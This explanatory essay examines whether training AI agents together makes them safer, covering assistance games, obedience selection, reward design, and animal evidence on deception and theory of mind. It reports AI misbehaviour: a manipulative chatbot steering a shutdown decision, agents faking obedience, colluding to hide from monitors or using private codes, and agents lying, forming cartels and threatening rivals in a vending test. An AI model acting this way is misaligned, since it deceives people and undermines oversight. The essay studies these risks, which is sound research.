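Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. The same reasoning applies to an off switch. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by letting someone stop it, while an uncertain machine can treat an attempt to stop it as evidence that it was about to do harm.

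Take a household robot that thinks there is a 75% chance its owner prefers tea to coffee. Making tea is worth +1 if she does and −1 if she doesn't. Making it unasked is worth 0.5 on average, while waiting for her approval is worth 0.75. Now let the owner give the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, and write p for the robot's probability that she prefers tea. Waiting is then worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1, so waiting is better than acting only if

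e < 1 − p.

The robot defers to its owner only while it estimates that she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.75, it defers if her error rate is no higher than 25%, and this limit falls as the robot grows more confident.

This approach therefore depends on P(a_H | s, θ), the machine's model of how people behave given what they want. Suppose a robot starts at even odds on whether its owner prefers tea or coffee, and assumes that tea drinkers put the kettle on 90% of mornings and coffee drinkers 30%. Each morning it sees the kettle on, it triples the odds in favour of tea. But its owner makes her coffee with a kettle, so seeing the kettle on isn't evidence for tea. After five such mornings the robot puts the odds at 243 to 1, and it will wait for her approval only if it thinks she errs less than about 0.4% of the time. Otherwise, its false assumption leads it to stop deferring.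 More observations of the same kind will only make it surer. Human behaviour in general is much harder to model than kettle use, since people forget, change their minds and act against their own interests.

A shared reward also doesn't rule out manipulation. For example, a chatbot's user might be deciding whether to ask it to shut down. An honest chatbot lets her decide and then does what she asks. A manipulative one talks her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then disobeys. Both chatbots produce the outcome she wants and earn the same reward, but only the honest one leaves her in control. Developers who want people to stay in control would have to make that a separate goal.

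Assistance games therefore support a fairly specific kind of social training, in which the other agent is a person who knows something the machine doesn't. Training among other AI systems doesn't provide this by itself. If developers simulate the person to save time, they have to base the simulation on a model of human behaviour, and the machine also learns that model's mistakes.

### Selecting for obedience

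Ngo proposes creating the same inequality of knowledge between two AI agents. He presents the idea in *Shaping safer goals*, a series of essays whose techniques he calls speculative brainstorming. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker receives the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions, only short commands and feedback. To get any reward, the worker has to learn to infer what the planner wants and do it.

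The details of the setup are meant to stop the worker from learning something other than following orders. The planner's instructions and reward change even within a single episode, so a worker that settles on its own idea of the task does worse by ignoring new commands. Each worker also serves many different planners, so that it doesn't just learn the habits of one. The pair practises on a very wide range of tasks, and Ngo hopes that for any unwanted goal the worker might pick up, such as hoarding resources, some of these tasks will make pursuing that goal a worse strategy than following orders. The designers then wouldn't have to anticipate and penalise every bad motive.

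Ngo takes his inspiration from the evolution of altruism. In some models, altruism spreads because cooperators meet one another more often than they would by chance. Human evolution under different conditions might therefore have made people kinder. For example, if our ancestors had been able to see one another's intentions directly, cooperation would have benefited them more often. Ngo similarly suggests other changes to training that should make obedience more useful. Designers could let the worker see only a small part of its surroundings, keep most useful knowledge in a record that agents pass on to one another, or set tasks that fail without central coordination.

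Ordinary subagent training looks similar, but if the subagents are trained along with the orchestrator and the reward depends only on whether the job succeeds, a subagent that sees a mistake in its orders gains by ignoring them. Ngo's plan has the same weakness wherever the worker knows more than the planner, so he wants to restrict what the worker can see. That may be hard to do with the systems that most worry him, because people will want to use those systems for tasks where the systems know more than their supervisors.

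Ngo's main concern is that a worker could learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents without wanting to obey humans, who are very different. He would include people in the training, though he expects their time to be too expensive for more than a small part of it. He would also test agents among unfamiliar AI systems in new simulated environments, and count it as evidence of safety if some of them followed the others' commands.

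Such tests can't easily show why an agent obeys. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that developers who teach norms by scoring behaviour select for systems that comply when they expect to be evaluated. According to *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), an agent that follows a norm and one that does whatever is rewarded act the same wherever someone would notice a deviation, so training can't separate the two. Ngo's varied tasks could expose a worker that secretly cares about food or territory, because those goals conflict with its orders in some of the tasks. But they could not expose a worker that cares only about earning reward, because obedience earns reward in all of his environments.

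*Norms at a Price* concludes that developers should build systems that lack the most dangerous options, and rely on trained dispositions and human oversight for the vaguer cases. That would limit the damage a falsely obedient worker could do, but it would also lose part of the appeal of Ngo's plan, which didn't require anyone to list the dangers in advance.

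## The case that rewards matter more than company

Each proposal for making AI safer through social training depends on what the training rewards. Ngo's worker, for example, learns to obey because its training rewards obedience. Some researchers therefore doubt that training among other agents has any fixed effect on alignment. They think the effect depends mostly on the reward and on the drives a system already has when it meets the others.

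### The same players with a different reward

A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how much the reward can matter. Keep the two players and the table of payoffs, but train each player on its own payoff plus some multiple w of the other's:

R₁ = r₁ + w · r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the payoffs in the table. At w = 0 this is the ordinary game. At w = 1 the players share one total, so the game is common-payoff. At w = −1 each player cares only about beating the other, so the game is zero-sum.

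If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 + 3w and defecting earns 5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 5w and defecting earns 1 + w. Cooperating is therefore better against a cooperator when w is above 2/3, and against a defector when w is above 1/4. The other player's behaviour changes the better choice only when w is between 1/4 and 2/3. Above that range a player should always cooperate, and below it a player should always defect.

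This holds for a single round. When the game repeats, a partner that copies the other player's last move can make cooperation the more rewarding choice even at w = 0, so the other agents still matter. The formula also covers only the two players. At w = 1 they will cooperate even when it harms a third party, including the person they work for, unless the designers also include that person's interests in the reward.

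### Drives that good company cannot supply

Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, argues that starting drives matter in *Two paths forward*, part of his series on brain-like AGI, a future system that learns and forms motives roughly as a human brain does. On his account, one part of the brain learns concepts from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold innate drives. These drives are circuits that sometimes make people find it rewarding to help somebody, rather than ideas like "altruism". In an AI system, the reward function would play the role of these drives.

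Byrnes thinks a system needs both suitable social drives and suitable experience to end up with kind goals. Experience alone isn't enough. People occasionally raise a wolf or a chimpanzee at home from birth, with plenty of affection and firm boundaries, and some of these cases end in terrible injuries. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that evolution had to build a child's kind response to loving parents, so a machine built only to make paperclips would keep that goal even after a loving upbringing.

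Yudkowsky's point also applies to bad treatment. A machine won't resent its low status or plot revenge on its makers unless something in its design produces that reaction. This removes one reason to fear social training. It doesn't address Ngo's main worry, because the agents he describes hoard for reward rather than out of resentment.

The tame foxes fit Byrnes's account fairly well, since the breeders changed what the foxes inherited rather than how they grew up. Byrnes plans to work out how human social drives operate, edit them, and build the edited versions into an AI. He would weaken drives such as rage, lust for power and schadenfreude, which is pleasure in other people's misfortune. He believes that schadenfreude and compassion have separate circuits, so designers could weaken one and strengthen the other, though with side effects. Other pairs of good and bad drives may be impossible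 to separate.

Evolving social drives in a simulation, instead of deriving them from neuroscience, could easily produce bad drives along with good ones, as human evolution produced spite and a hunger for status along with compassion. The designers would then have a network with mixed drives and wouldn't know which part did what. The network would also lack a human upbringing and a human body, which might otherwise reassure them. That lack is one reason Byrnes thinks even his own plan needs a theory of how drives and experience combine.

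Byrnes also doubts that early training has a lasting effect on a system that keeps learning. Parents can shape a child's behaviour at home, but children who grow up and move to a distant city often settle into whatever behaviour suits them there. He treats this as a starting point, but adds that people from different cultures do end up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AGI might take irreversible actions, or edit itself, before later experience could correct what it learned early.

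Byrnes thinks raising a system with the right drives in a loving family would probably work, but it would be slow. If the system could run at 1,000 times human speed, it could get 20 years of experience in about a week, but thousands of hours of live conversation would take far longer. He suggests it might learn mostly by watching people, perhaps on sped-up videos with labels showing whom to admire. If that worked, the system would need little company of any kind.

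All this concerns systems that nobody has built. A language model differs from the paperclip machine because it starts with tendencies from human writing, and training among other agents might bring those out. Byrnes's argument is still a reason to doubt that company alone would select the good tendencies, because the reward determines which ones training strengthens.

### Skills that help and harm

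Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, often point out that social skills can be used for good or harm. An agent that can tell what a partner believes can use that knowledge to explain something clearly or to choose the lie most likely to work. Agents that can signal each other privately can coordinate a rescue or a price-fixing scheme.

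The same ability to make binding commitments can produce a fair deal or extortion. Suppose the first player in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can prove that it will cooperate if the second player does, and otherwise defect. The second player now gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both cooperate and score 3. If players can also transfer points, the first player could instead commit to cooperate only if the second player both cooperates and hands over 1.5 points. The second player then gets 1.5 by giving in and at most 1 by refusing, so it gives in, and the first player ends up with 4.5.

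*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' incentives. Better social skills should reduce miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims get in each other's way. They may also reduce conflict, if the agents use them to find a deal. But they probably make collusion worse, since collusion is cooperation that people didn't want. A general "cooperativeness" score would therefore be a poor guide to safety.

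The practical advice is to favour skills that help more than they harm. Checking whether another agent keeps its promises seems a better choice than predicting which threats will frighten it. But whether a skill helps more than it harms depends on the setting, and training an agent to resist exploitation may also teach it how to exploit others.

### Three kinds of reward and their hazards

Anderson distinguishes three kinds of training and expects a different problem from each. In fully cooperative training, the risk is that agents defer too much. OpenAI believes that subagent training was an important reason its agents deferred to others during the Hugging Face break-in. An agent that has always earned reward by doing what the group needs may abandon its own task when a group of strangers asks it to. Limits on tokens and turns also push agents towards short messages, which may be harder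 for people to read.

*Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi-agent* examines why some agents gave up reward of their own to help others. Ordinary reward hacking can't explain this, because it would raise an agent's own reward. The paper proposes that the agents had trained on a group reward. In the formula above, an action that lowers an agent's own reward by c and raises the others' total reward by b increases its training reward when wb > c. With w = 1, giving up one point to bring three teammates a point each is a net gain of two. The agent could then keep the habit in a setting where only its own score counts. This is still a hypothesis, but it shows how an ordinary reward can lead to sacrifice.

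If training instead rewards each agent for its contribution, agents gain by looking useful. Anderson expects free-riding, false claims of credit and attempts to hide work so that nobody else can take credit for it. In his example, agents doing automated research can all see each other's changes to the code. If training reinforces whichever agent made the best contribution, agents may start to disguise what they have done. He says the scheme might still improve performance, which would give companies a reason to tolerate this behavior. He cites no case of agents behaving this way yet.

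Competitive training rewards agents for beating rivals, so Anderson expects them to exploit other agents and seek power over them. He also warns that an agent that learns to resist manipulation by rivals may hold more tightly to its current goal, making it harder for its developers to correct.

He has some evidence for this. In Vending Bench Arena, a test where AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to make the model resist adversarial agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This is closer to a proper comparison than most evidence on the subject, but because Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, it is unclear which one was responsible.

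A monitor that penalises the bad behaviour won't necessarily fix this. Anderson argues that as long as the behaviour helps an agent earn reward, training will favour agents that do it more subtly or collude to hide it from the monitor.

His comparison supports the view that the effects of social training depend on the reward. It gives less support to the hope that developers can simply pick a safe reward. They want agents that cooperate without colluding, and that resist bad influences while still accepting correction. Raising or lowering w doesn't achieve that, because the right behaviour depends on who is asking and why.

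### Whether the model or its training was at fault

In Patel's September 2026 interview, Noam Brown discussed how much multi-agent training was to blame for the Hugging Face break-in. According to 许's summary of the interview for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, Brown said the central problem was a misaligned model, not the multi-agent design. Cooperative agents can work together on the right task or on collecting the wrong reward.

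But Brown also suspected that training had contributed. The agents were supposed to be working alone when they found a way to communicate. He thought they had met other agents in training only in highly cooperative settings, and that the habit of cooperating had carried over.

The two claims are compatible, but the first doesn't rule out training as a cause, because a model's training is part of the reason it turns out misaligned. A model inclined to cheat but with no habit of teamwork might have cheated alone. A well-aligned model with that habit might have swapped messages about permitted work, or left the others alone. The damage may have required both the inclination to cheat and the habit of teamwork.

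Brown nevertheless defends cooperative training. 许 reports that he sees the alternative as training agents to oppose and deceive one another. In his view, cooperation at least turns the problem of aligning a thousand agents into one of aligning a single whole. He acknowledged that people inside OpenAI still disagree about this.

The drawback of this defence is that agents that act as one also misbehave together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of misbehaving. If their failures are independent, about ten will misbehave, and the chance that all 1,000 do is practically zero. If they always act as one, there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten either way, but ten scattered offenders are much easier to catch and contain than a thousand working together. Brown himself wants the rate of cheating and scheming in alignment tests to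 be close to zero rather than 1%, and unity among agents makes that standard more important.

Developers also have more options than Brown's defence suggests. They could train agents to work closely with assigned teammates but ignore instructions from agents they have no reason to trust. Employees usually manage to do both. It is an open question whether models can learn this without also becoming stubborn towards people.

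### Where the three views part

The dispute is partly about whether social training teaches an AI to infer what others think and to form a self-model, a representation of its own states and dispositions. Ngo's chief executive would need both to feign obedience, and Hadfield's newcomer needs some of the same understanding to notice disapproval. People who think rewards matter more than company expect these abilities to develop where predicting others earns reward, and don't consider them good or bad in themselves.

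The views also make different predictions about deceit and cooperation. If rivalry itself strongly encourages deceit, agents should deceive even when the reward barely favors it. If the reward matters most, similar agents should become more honest or more deceptive as designers change the payoffs. If agents instead stayed mostly honest or mostly deceptive under many different rewards, that would count against the second view.

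Readable messages would strengthen the case for social training, because agents that have to explain themselves to one another leave a record that people can check. If agents develop private codes, or hide a second meaning in innocent-looking messages, people may trust the record when they shouldn't.

Habits learned in a training environment, good or bad, matter little unless they carry over to real work. Critics assume that deceit or misplaced loyalty will carry over, and optimists assume the same of obedience and respect for norms. Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that either kind of habit will last in a system that keeps learning.

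The remaining disagreement is about whether the method can be useful to developers. A reward that produces safer behaviour in a small game is encouraging, but it has to keep working when the agents are more capable and the judge makes mistakes. It also has to produce better results than the same effort spent on training a model alone.

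## What animals show about social life, mind-reading and deceit

People on both sides of the dispute over social training appeal to evolution. Ngo traces human manipulation and desire for power to competition among our ancestors, and one of his critics replies that social life also made people honest. Both assume that living in groups shaped how animals understand and influence one another. Biologists have tested that assumption for decades, with mixed results.

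### The social intelligence hypothesis

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, primates became clever mainly because they had to deal with one another. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, noted that apes can solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees do fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by trial and error or by copying, which takes much less reasoning.

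Humphrey concluded that the hard problems came from other members of the group. A monkey trying to change another's behaviour has to think several moves ahead, as in chess, because the other monkey may change its tactics in response. If outwitting others leads to more offspring, any inherited trait that helps will spread, and every animal will then face cleverer opponents. Humphrey called this a ratchet. It works much like the autocurriculum in the hide-and-seek experiment, with offspring in place of reward. He expected it to stop when social arguments left animals too little time to find food.

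He proposed that the main role of creative intelligence was to hold society together. Members of a group gain by preserving it as well as by exploiting one another. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 collection *Machiavellian Intelligence* put more weight on exploitation and gave the hypothesis its other common name.

### Deception among primates

Byrne and Whiten also asked primate researchers for records of tactical deception. They defined it as using normal behaviour in a way that another animal is likely to misread, to the deceiver's advantage. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that heard a rival coming up behind him and wiped the fearful grin off his face before turning round.

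Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, compared field records of deception from 18 species. After allowing for how much researchers had watched each species, they found more deception in species with a larger neocortex, the part of the brain most closely linked to learning and intelligence. But species that lived in larger groups did not deceive significantly more, which fits poorly with the idea that group living itself leads to deceit.

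McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, looked at cooperation instead. In their model, an animal that cooperates gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Conditional cooperators try to help only other cooperators, though they also help open defectors by mistake in a fraction s of meetings. Deceivers never help anyone, but pay a cost d to hide this, and cooperators fail to recognise them with probability q. Among cooperators, a rare deceiver does better than the cooperators do if

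b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c.

Suppose b = 1.5, c = 0.5, s = 0.2 and d = 0.1. Two cooperators who meet then earn 1 each. A deceiver that goes unrecognised 80% of the time earns 1.16, so deception spreads. If it goes unrecognised only half the time, it earns 0.8 and dies out. An open defector earns 0.3. Rewarding good behaviour therefore favours faking it, unless cooperators are good at spotting fakes. If deceivers do take over, open defectors displace them because they put no effort into hiding. In the model, deceivers and cooperators can coexist for long only if deceivers become easier to spot as they become more common.

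McNally and Jackson then scored 24 primate species from 0 to 3, with a point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species with higher scores had more recorded deception, while neocortex size no longer had a significant effect. As McNally and Jackson warn, the records are almost all anecdotes. Observers may simply notice more deception in species that do more together. Even so, the model shows that cooperation can encourage deceit without any general increase in rivalry. For this to happen, a deceiver has to gain by taking help without returning it, which agents with a shared reward generally can't do.

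### Brains, fruit and company

For a long time, the main evidence for the social intelligence hypothesis was that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) repeated the test with more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies. Once they allowed for body size and shared ancestry, fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters, while group size, social system and mating system did not explain the differences. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien suggests that fruit may take more thought to find and eat, because it is scattered in time and space and often has a tough skin, and that it also provides more of the energy a large brain needs.

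The debate continued. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a statistical method that allows for brains adapting slowly when a species changes its way of life. In their main sample of 128 species, those with more complex social lives tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eaters tended to have smaller ones, possibly because leaves take a lot of energy to digest. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, defended the social account with a review of 44 published analyses. They found that sociality is linked to the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, whereas diet is linked to brain size relative to the body, so the disagreement is partly about which measure of brain size to use.

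Relying on brain size at all may also be a mistake. DeCasien, Barton and Higham, in *Understanding the human brain*, point out that different parts of the brain evolved separately. In some monkeys and apes, more than half of the neocortex processes visual information, so a larger brain could partly reflect better eyesight for finding fruit. They conclude that the evidence does not clearly support the social hypothesis, though social life may still have shaped particular parts of the brain.

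MacLean, Sandel and colleagues avoided this problem in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (2013) by testing the animals' abilities directly. They gave 96 lemurs from six species a social task and a nonsocial task. Species that typically live in larger groups did better only on the social task. Six species is a very small sample, but the result suggests that social life improves social skills in particular. Humphrey claimed a broader effect, and Ngo's route to general intelligence would need one.

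### What thieving jays and listening ravens know

Members of the crow family hide food and steal one another's stores, so they have reason to keep track of who is watching. In 2001, Emery and Clayton tested whether scrub jays do this. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner call the experiment a landmark. Each jay hid worms in a tray of sand, either while another jay watched or with the other jay's view blocked. Three hours later, the jay that had hidden the worms got the tray back in private, together with a new tray.

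The first group of seven jays had watched another bird hide food and then stolen it. When these jays recovered worms they had hidden themselves, they re-hid 44% of them if another bird had watched them hide the worms, compared with 6% if they had been alone, and they mostly chose new places. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 28% and 8%. A second group had often watched other jays hide food but had never stolen any, and these birds hardly moved their worms. A third group had stolen food without seeing anyone hide it, and they behaved like the first. So having stolen food was apparently enough to produce the habit, while only watching other jays hide it wasn't enough.

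Emery and Clayton suggested that the jays used their own experience as thieves to anticipate theft by others. The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli proposed instead that the birds had learned to move their food after being watched, which they could do without any idea of what the watcher knew.

Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, offered another explanation. They built a simulated jay that hides more food when stressed, and they assumed that an onlooker causes stress. The extra hiding confuses its memory, so it later searches empty places. These failures cause more stress, and it starts moving food again. The simulated birds reproduced the main pattern even though they could not represent another bird's mind or remember whether anyone had watched them. Perhaps only the thieves had learned that trays can move between cages,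 so only they found a neighbour threatening.

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the stress model on eight jays. The researchers stole all the food the birds had hidden, which should have been very stressful, but the birds did not hide more afterwards. In a second test, the jays hid peanuts in the same tray with and without an onlooker, and the researchers marked the peanuts to tell the two sets apart. The jays later took out a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden in front of the onlooker than of those they had hidden without one. This is good evidence against the stress model, but a simple learned rule could still explain what the jays did.

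Bugnyar and his co-authors addressed a different problem with earlier experiments, which was that a bird could react to a rival's gaze, or to its memory of that gaze, without understanding that the rival could see. Each of their hand-raised ravens first learned to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding in the next room. The raven then received its own food while one peephole was open and a hidden loudspeaker played raven sounds next door. It had no rival to look at, and none of the ravens had ever met another raven at a peephole.

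When the nine ravens could hear other ravens, they hid their food faster and went back to improve their hiding places less often if a peephole was open than if the peepholes were closed. Their behaviour with the peephole open did not differ significantly from their behaviour when other ravens could watch through an open window. They had probably generalised from their own experience of looking through the hole. Their understanding had limits, though, because as a group they did not reliably choose hiding places out of view of the open peephole.

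*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) describes five experiments on another member of the crow family, including replications of earlier work. The jays showed little sign of taking account of what an onlooker could see or wanted to eat. This doesn't refute the findings in scrub jays and ravens, which are different species, but it is a reason for caution about effects that rest on seven or nine birds.

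### Solitary octopuses and deceptive cuttlefish

Many cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, are clever but have little social life, so company isn't necessary for intelligence. Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) argue in *Grow Smart and Die Young* that the usual social explanation can't account for cephalopods' large brains and flexible behaviour. They suggest that losing the external shell exposed cephalopods to many more predators, and that this helped drive the evolution of intelligence. A newer comparison, described in the London School of Economics' *Ecological factors not social behaviour explain brain size in cephalopods*, found larger brains in species living in shallow water near the seafloor, where there is more to eat and more to learn about.

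Deceit also doesn't seem to require a rich social life. A courting male mourning cuttlefish sometimes shows male colours to a female on one side of his body and female colours to a rival on the other. Brown, Garwood and Williamson (2012), in *It pays to cheat*, found that males did this 39% of the time when one female and one rival were present, and never in other social situations. They conclude, however, that social life played a key role in the evolution of cephalopod intelligence.

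That conclusion seems too strong. The display shows that mating can reward deceit, but the animal could produce it by following a simple rule about when to show which colours. *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods* finds no experimental evidence that any cephalopod can take another animal's perspective. An AI agent might likewise learn to send a misleading signal because doing so earns reward, without representing what anyone believes.

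### Rivals, partners and tame foxes

Chimpanzees show more clearly that an animal can understand others better when competing than when cooperating. In a 2001 experiment by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The low-ranking chimpanzee did better when the dominant one hadn't seen where the food was. Yet chimpanzees often do badly when a helpful person points to hidden food. Hare and Tomasello later found that chimpanzees did better when a person reached for the food as a rival than when a person pointed it out. A likely reason is that wild chimpanzees often compete for food but rarely get such help in finding it.

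The tame foxes that Ecoffet and colleagues used as an example of later selection are the opposite case. Hare and his colleagues reported in 2005 that fox pups from the tame line followed human gestures about as well as dog puppies, and better than ordinary farm foxes. The breeders had chosen the parents only for tameness, so this skill was a by-product. The foxes may have gained a new ability, or they may have lost a fear that had kept them from using an old one. Either way, selection for friendliness made them better at understanding people, which fits Byrnes's emphasis on built-in drives.

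These cases suggest that the results depended partly on what selection or experience rewarded, so social life alone doesn't explain them. Competition was associated with skill at reading rivals in chimpanzees, while breeding for tameness improved foxes' response to helpful gestures. The foxes are the strongest evidence because the breeders deliberately changed what they selected for, whereas most of the other comparisons are between species that differ in many ways.

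### Where the comparison with training fails

Evolution changes genes, which influence how a brain grows, and the animal has to learn the rest during its life. A raven can't pass on through its genes what it has learned about peepholes. Gradient training, the usual way of training neural networks, directly adjusts the connections that produce behaviour, and the next version of the system keeps the changes, so it resembles evolution in some ways and learning in others. The jays may be a better guide to it than comparisons of brain size, since the groups of jays differed in what they had experienced during their own lives, though even they started with an inherited habit of hiding food.

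Brains also use a lot of energy. Grabowski and his co-authors note that the human brain uses about 20% of an adult's resting energy, and about 66% at its peak in childhood. Much of the argument about fruit and leaves is therefore about how large a brain an animal's diet could fuel. Developers usually choose a neural network's size before training starts, so social life can't make it larger.

Competing animals usually have different genes, whereas agents in self-play are often copies of one network. When one copy deceives another, the network can learn from both sides, so it may get better at lying and at detecting lies at the same time. In McNally and Jackson's model, the success of deception depends on how well others detect it, so learning both skills together could change the outcome considerably.

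Finally, animals had to evolve social skills from nothing, whereas a language model already has some from human writing. Training it among other agents could mainly change how often it uses those skills.

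## Whether agents trained together come to model others and themselves

Much of the dispute over social training depends on whether agents develop internal models of other agents and of themselves. Biologists can't look inside a raven to see whether it represents what a rival knows, but researchers who train neural networks can record every number inside an agent and change any of them while it runs. They can therefore look for these models directly.

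### Three levels of evidence

Suppose two robots work in a warehouse, and one regularly passes the other the tool it needs. This is behavioural evidence that the helper represents its partner's goal, because a robot that did so would act this way. But the helper may have learned only to pass a hammer whenever it sees nails, just as a scrub jay may have learned only to move food that another bird saw it hide.

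Researchers look for evidence inside the network by recording the activity of the helper's artificial neurons and training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from that activity which tool the partner wants. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the helper's internal state contains that information. The helper may still not use it, because a network can carry information about the partner along from its input, such as a camera image, without acting on it.

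To get causal evidence, researchers have to change an agent's internal state and observe how its behaviour changes. Suppose they replace a helper's internal pattern for "my partner wants a hammer" with the pattern for "my partner wants a saw". If the helper then passes the saw, its representation of the partner's goal drives its behaviour.

To show that social training produced the representation, researchers would need both causal evidence and a comparison agent that trained alone on equally hard tasks and didn't develop the representation.

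### What Capture the Flag agents know about one another

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined the internal workings of agents that had both teammates and opponents. The DeepMind team trained 30 agents together on a video game in which two teams of two try to steal each other's flag. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, and teammates could not message each other. After about 450,000 five-minute games, the agents won more often than strong human players.

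The researchers then wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about five moments spanning the recent past, the present and the near future, which gave 200 facts to probe for, none of which the agents had been trained to store. The probe scored 91% on whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases, compared with 70% for an agent trained by ordinary self-play. Guessing would score 50%. Knowledge of the agent's own base appeared early in training, and knowledge of its teammate's situation came later.

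Some of the knowledge ended up in single neurons. One neuron was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games, but a single neuron carried it by about 200,000 games. Another neuron indicated whether an opponent was holding a flag.

This is good evidence that the agents kept track of others, but weaker evidence that they had a theory of mind. Who holds a flag is a fact about the game, and a neuron can track it without representing what anyone believes or wants. The screen also displays the status of the flags. When Jaderberg and colleagues checked which parts of the image affected the opponent neuron, they found that it responded to the opponent carrying the flag and, at one point, to the on-screen display. They didn't report changing the neurons to see whether the agents would play differently, and the self-play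 agent they used for comparison had also trained with other agents.

The result is mildly encouraging for oversight. If agents store facts about others in such a simple form, developers could monitor those facts during training, for instance to check whether an agent behaves differently when it detects a supervisor, though they would have to know in advance which facts to look for.

### Working out what a partner wants

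In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built a model of others into their agent rather than waiting for one to develop. The agent watches another agent move, then works out which goal would have led it to make the same move in the other's position.

In symbols, let π(a | s, z, z′) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s when its own goal is z and the other agent's goal is z′. After seeing the other agent take action a_other from position s_other, it looks for

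ẑ = the goal z that makes π(a_other | s_other, z, z_self) largest.

The agent estimates the other agent's goal by using its own policy with the two goals swapped. The network's weights stay fixed while the agent searches for this estimate, ẑ, which then becomes an input to its next decision.

The researchers tested this in three small games on a grid. In the coin game, two partners each have a favourite colour that the other can't see, and a third colour is worthless. Both receive the same reward,

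R = (coins of the first favourite)² + (coins of the second favourite)² − (worthless coins)²,

where each count covers the coins that both partners picked up. If they collect four coins of each favourite colour, they score 16 + 16 = 32. If they collect eight coins split four, two and two, they score 16 + 4 − 4 = 16. It therefore pays to find out quickly what the partner wants. Agents with the built-in mechanism picked up clearly more coins of their partner's colour than worthless ones.

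Agents without it didn't learn their partner's goal. They picked up as many worthless coins as coins of their partner's colour, even though they had also trained with a partner and would have earned more by learning its goal. Two of these versions were also trained to predict the partner's next move and got it right about half the time, but they still couldn't use its goal. The networks were small, so a larger one might have managed it. Still, this is a counterexample to the idea that agents will learn to model each other whenever doing so would earn them more reward.

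Agents with the mechanism correctly identified the other agent's goal in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes across the three games. Their estimate of that goal feeds directly into the policy, so the study offers something close to causal evidence that having a model of others is useful. When the researchers let the agent take five search steps per move instead of one, its performance in the coin game improved by 6.9%. But the researchers built the connection between estimate and action themselves, so the study doesn't show that training alongside other agents leads an agent to develop a model of them.

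Agents can also use the same skill against others. In a second game, two agents each had to collect ingredients for a recipe, but there were only enough for one of them to finish. Agents that inferred their opponent's recipe won about 75% to 80% of games against agents that didn't. Only the reward had changed from the coin game, where the same mechanism had made them better partners.

The method also assumes that the other agent is much like the one modeling it. That was reasonable in these games, where both players had learned similar tasks, but it is riskier with people. An AI assistant that interpreted its user's actions by imagining why it would have done the same thing could make the kettle robot's mistake and become increasingly certain of a preference the user didn't have.

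### An observer that never plays

An agent may be able to learn how others think without interacting with them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what simple agents would do in a grid of walls and coloured objects. ToMnet could see the whole grid and watch each agent's earlier episodes, but it never acted in the grid or received any reward from the agents' choices. One part of the network described an agent's lasting character, and another described the agent's state of mind in the current episode.

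ToMnet could tell different kinds of agent apart without labels. Some were blind, some could see a small area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that followed the walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

Rabinowitz and colleagues next adapted the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test in which a child watches a character leave an object somewhere, sees the object move while the character isn't looking, and has to say where the character will search for it. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object and then went elsewhere to complete a subtask. The objects sometimes swapped places at that moment. If the swap happened outside the agent's field of view, the agent would head back to where the object had been. The researchers report that ToMnet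 passed the test, predicting behaviour that made sense only if the agent held a false belief.

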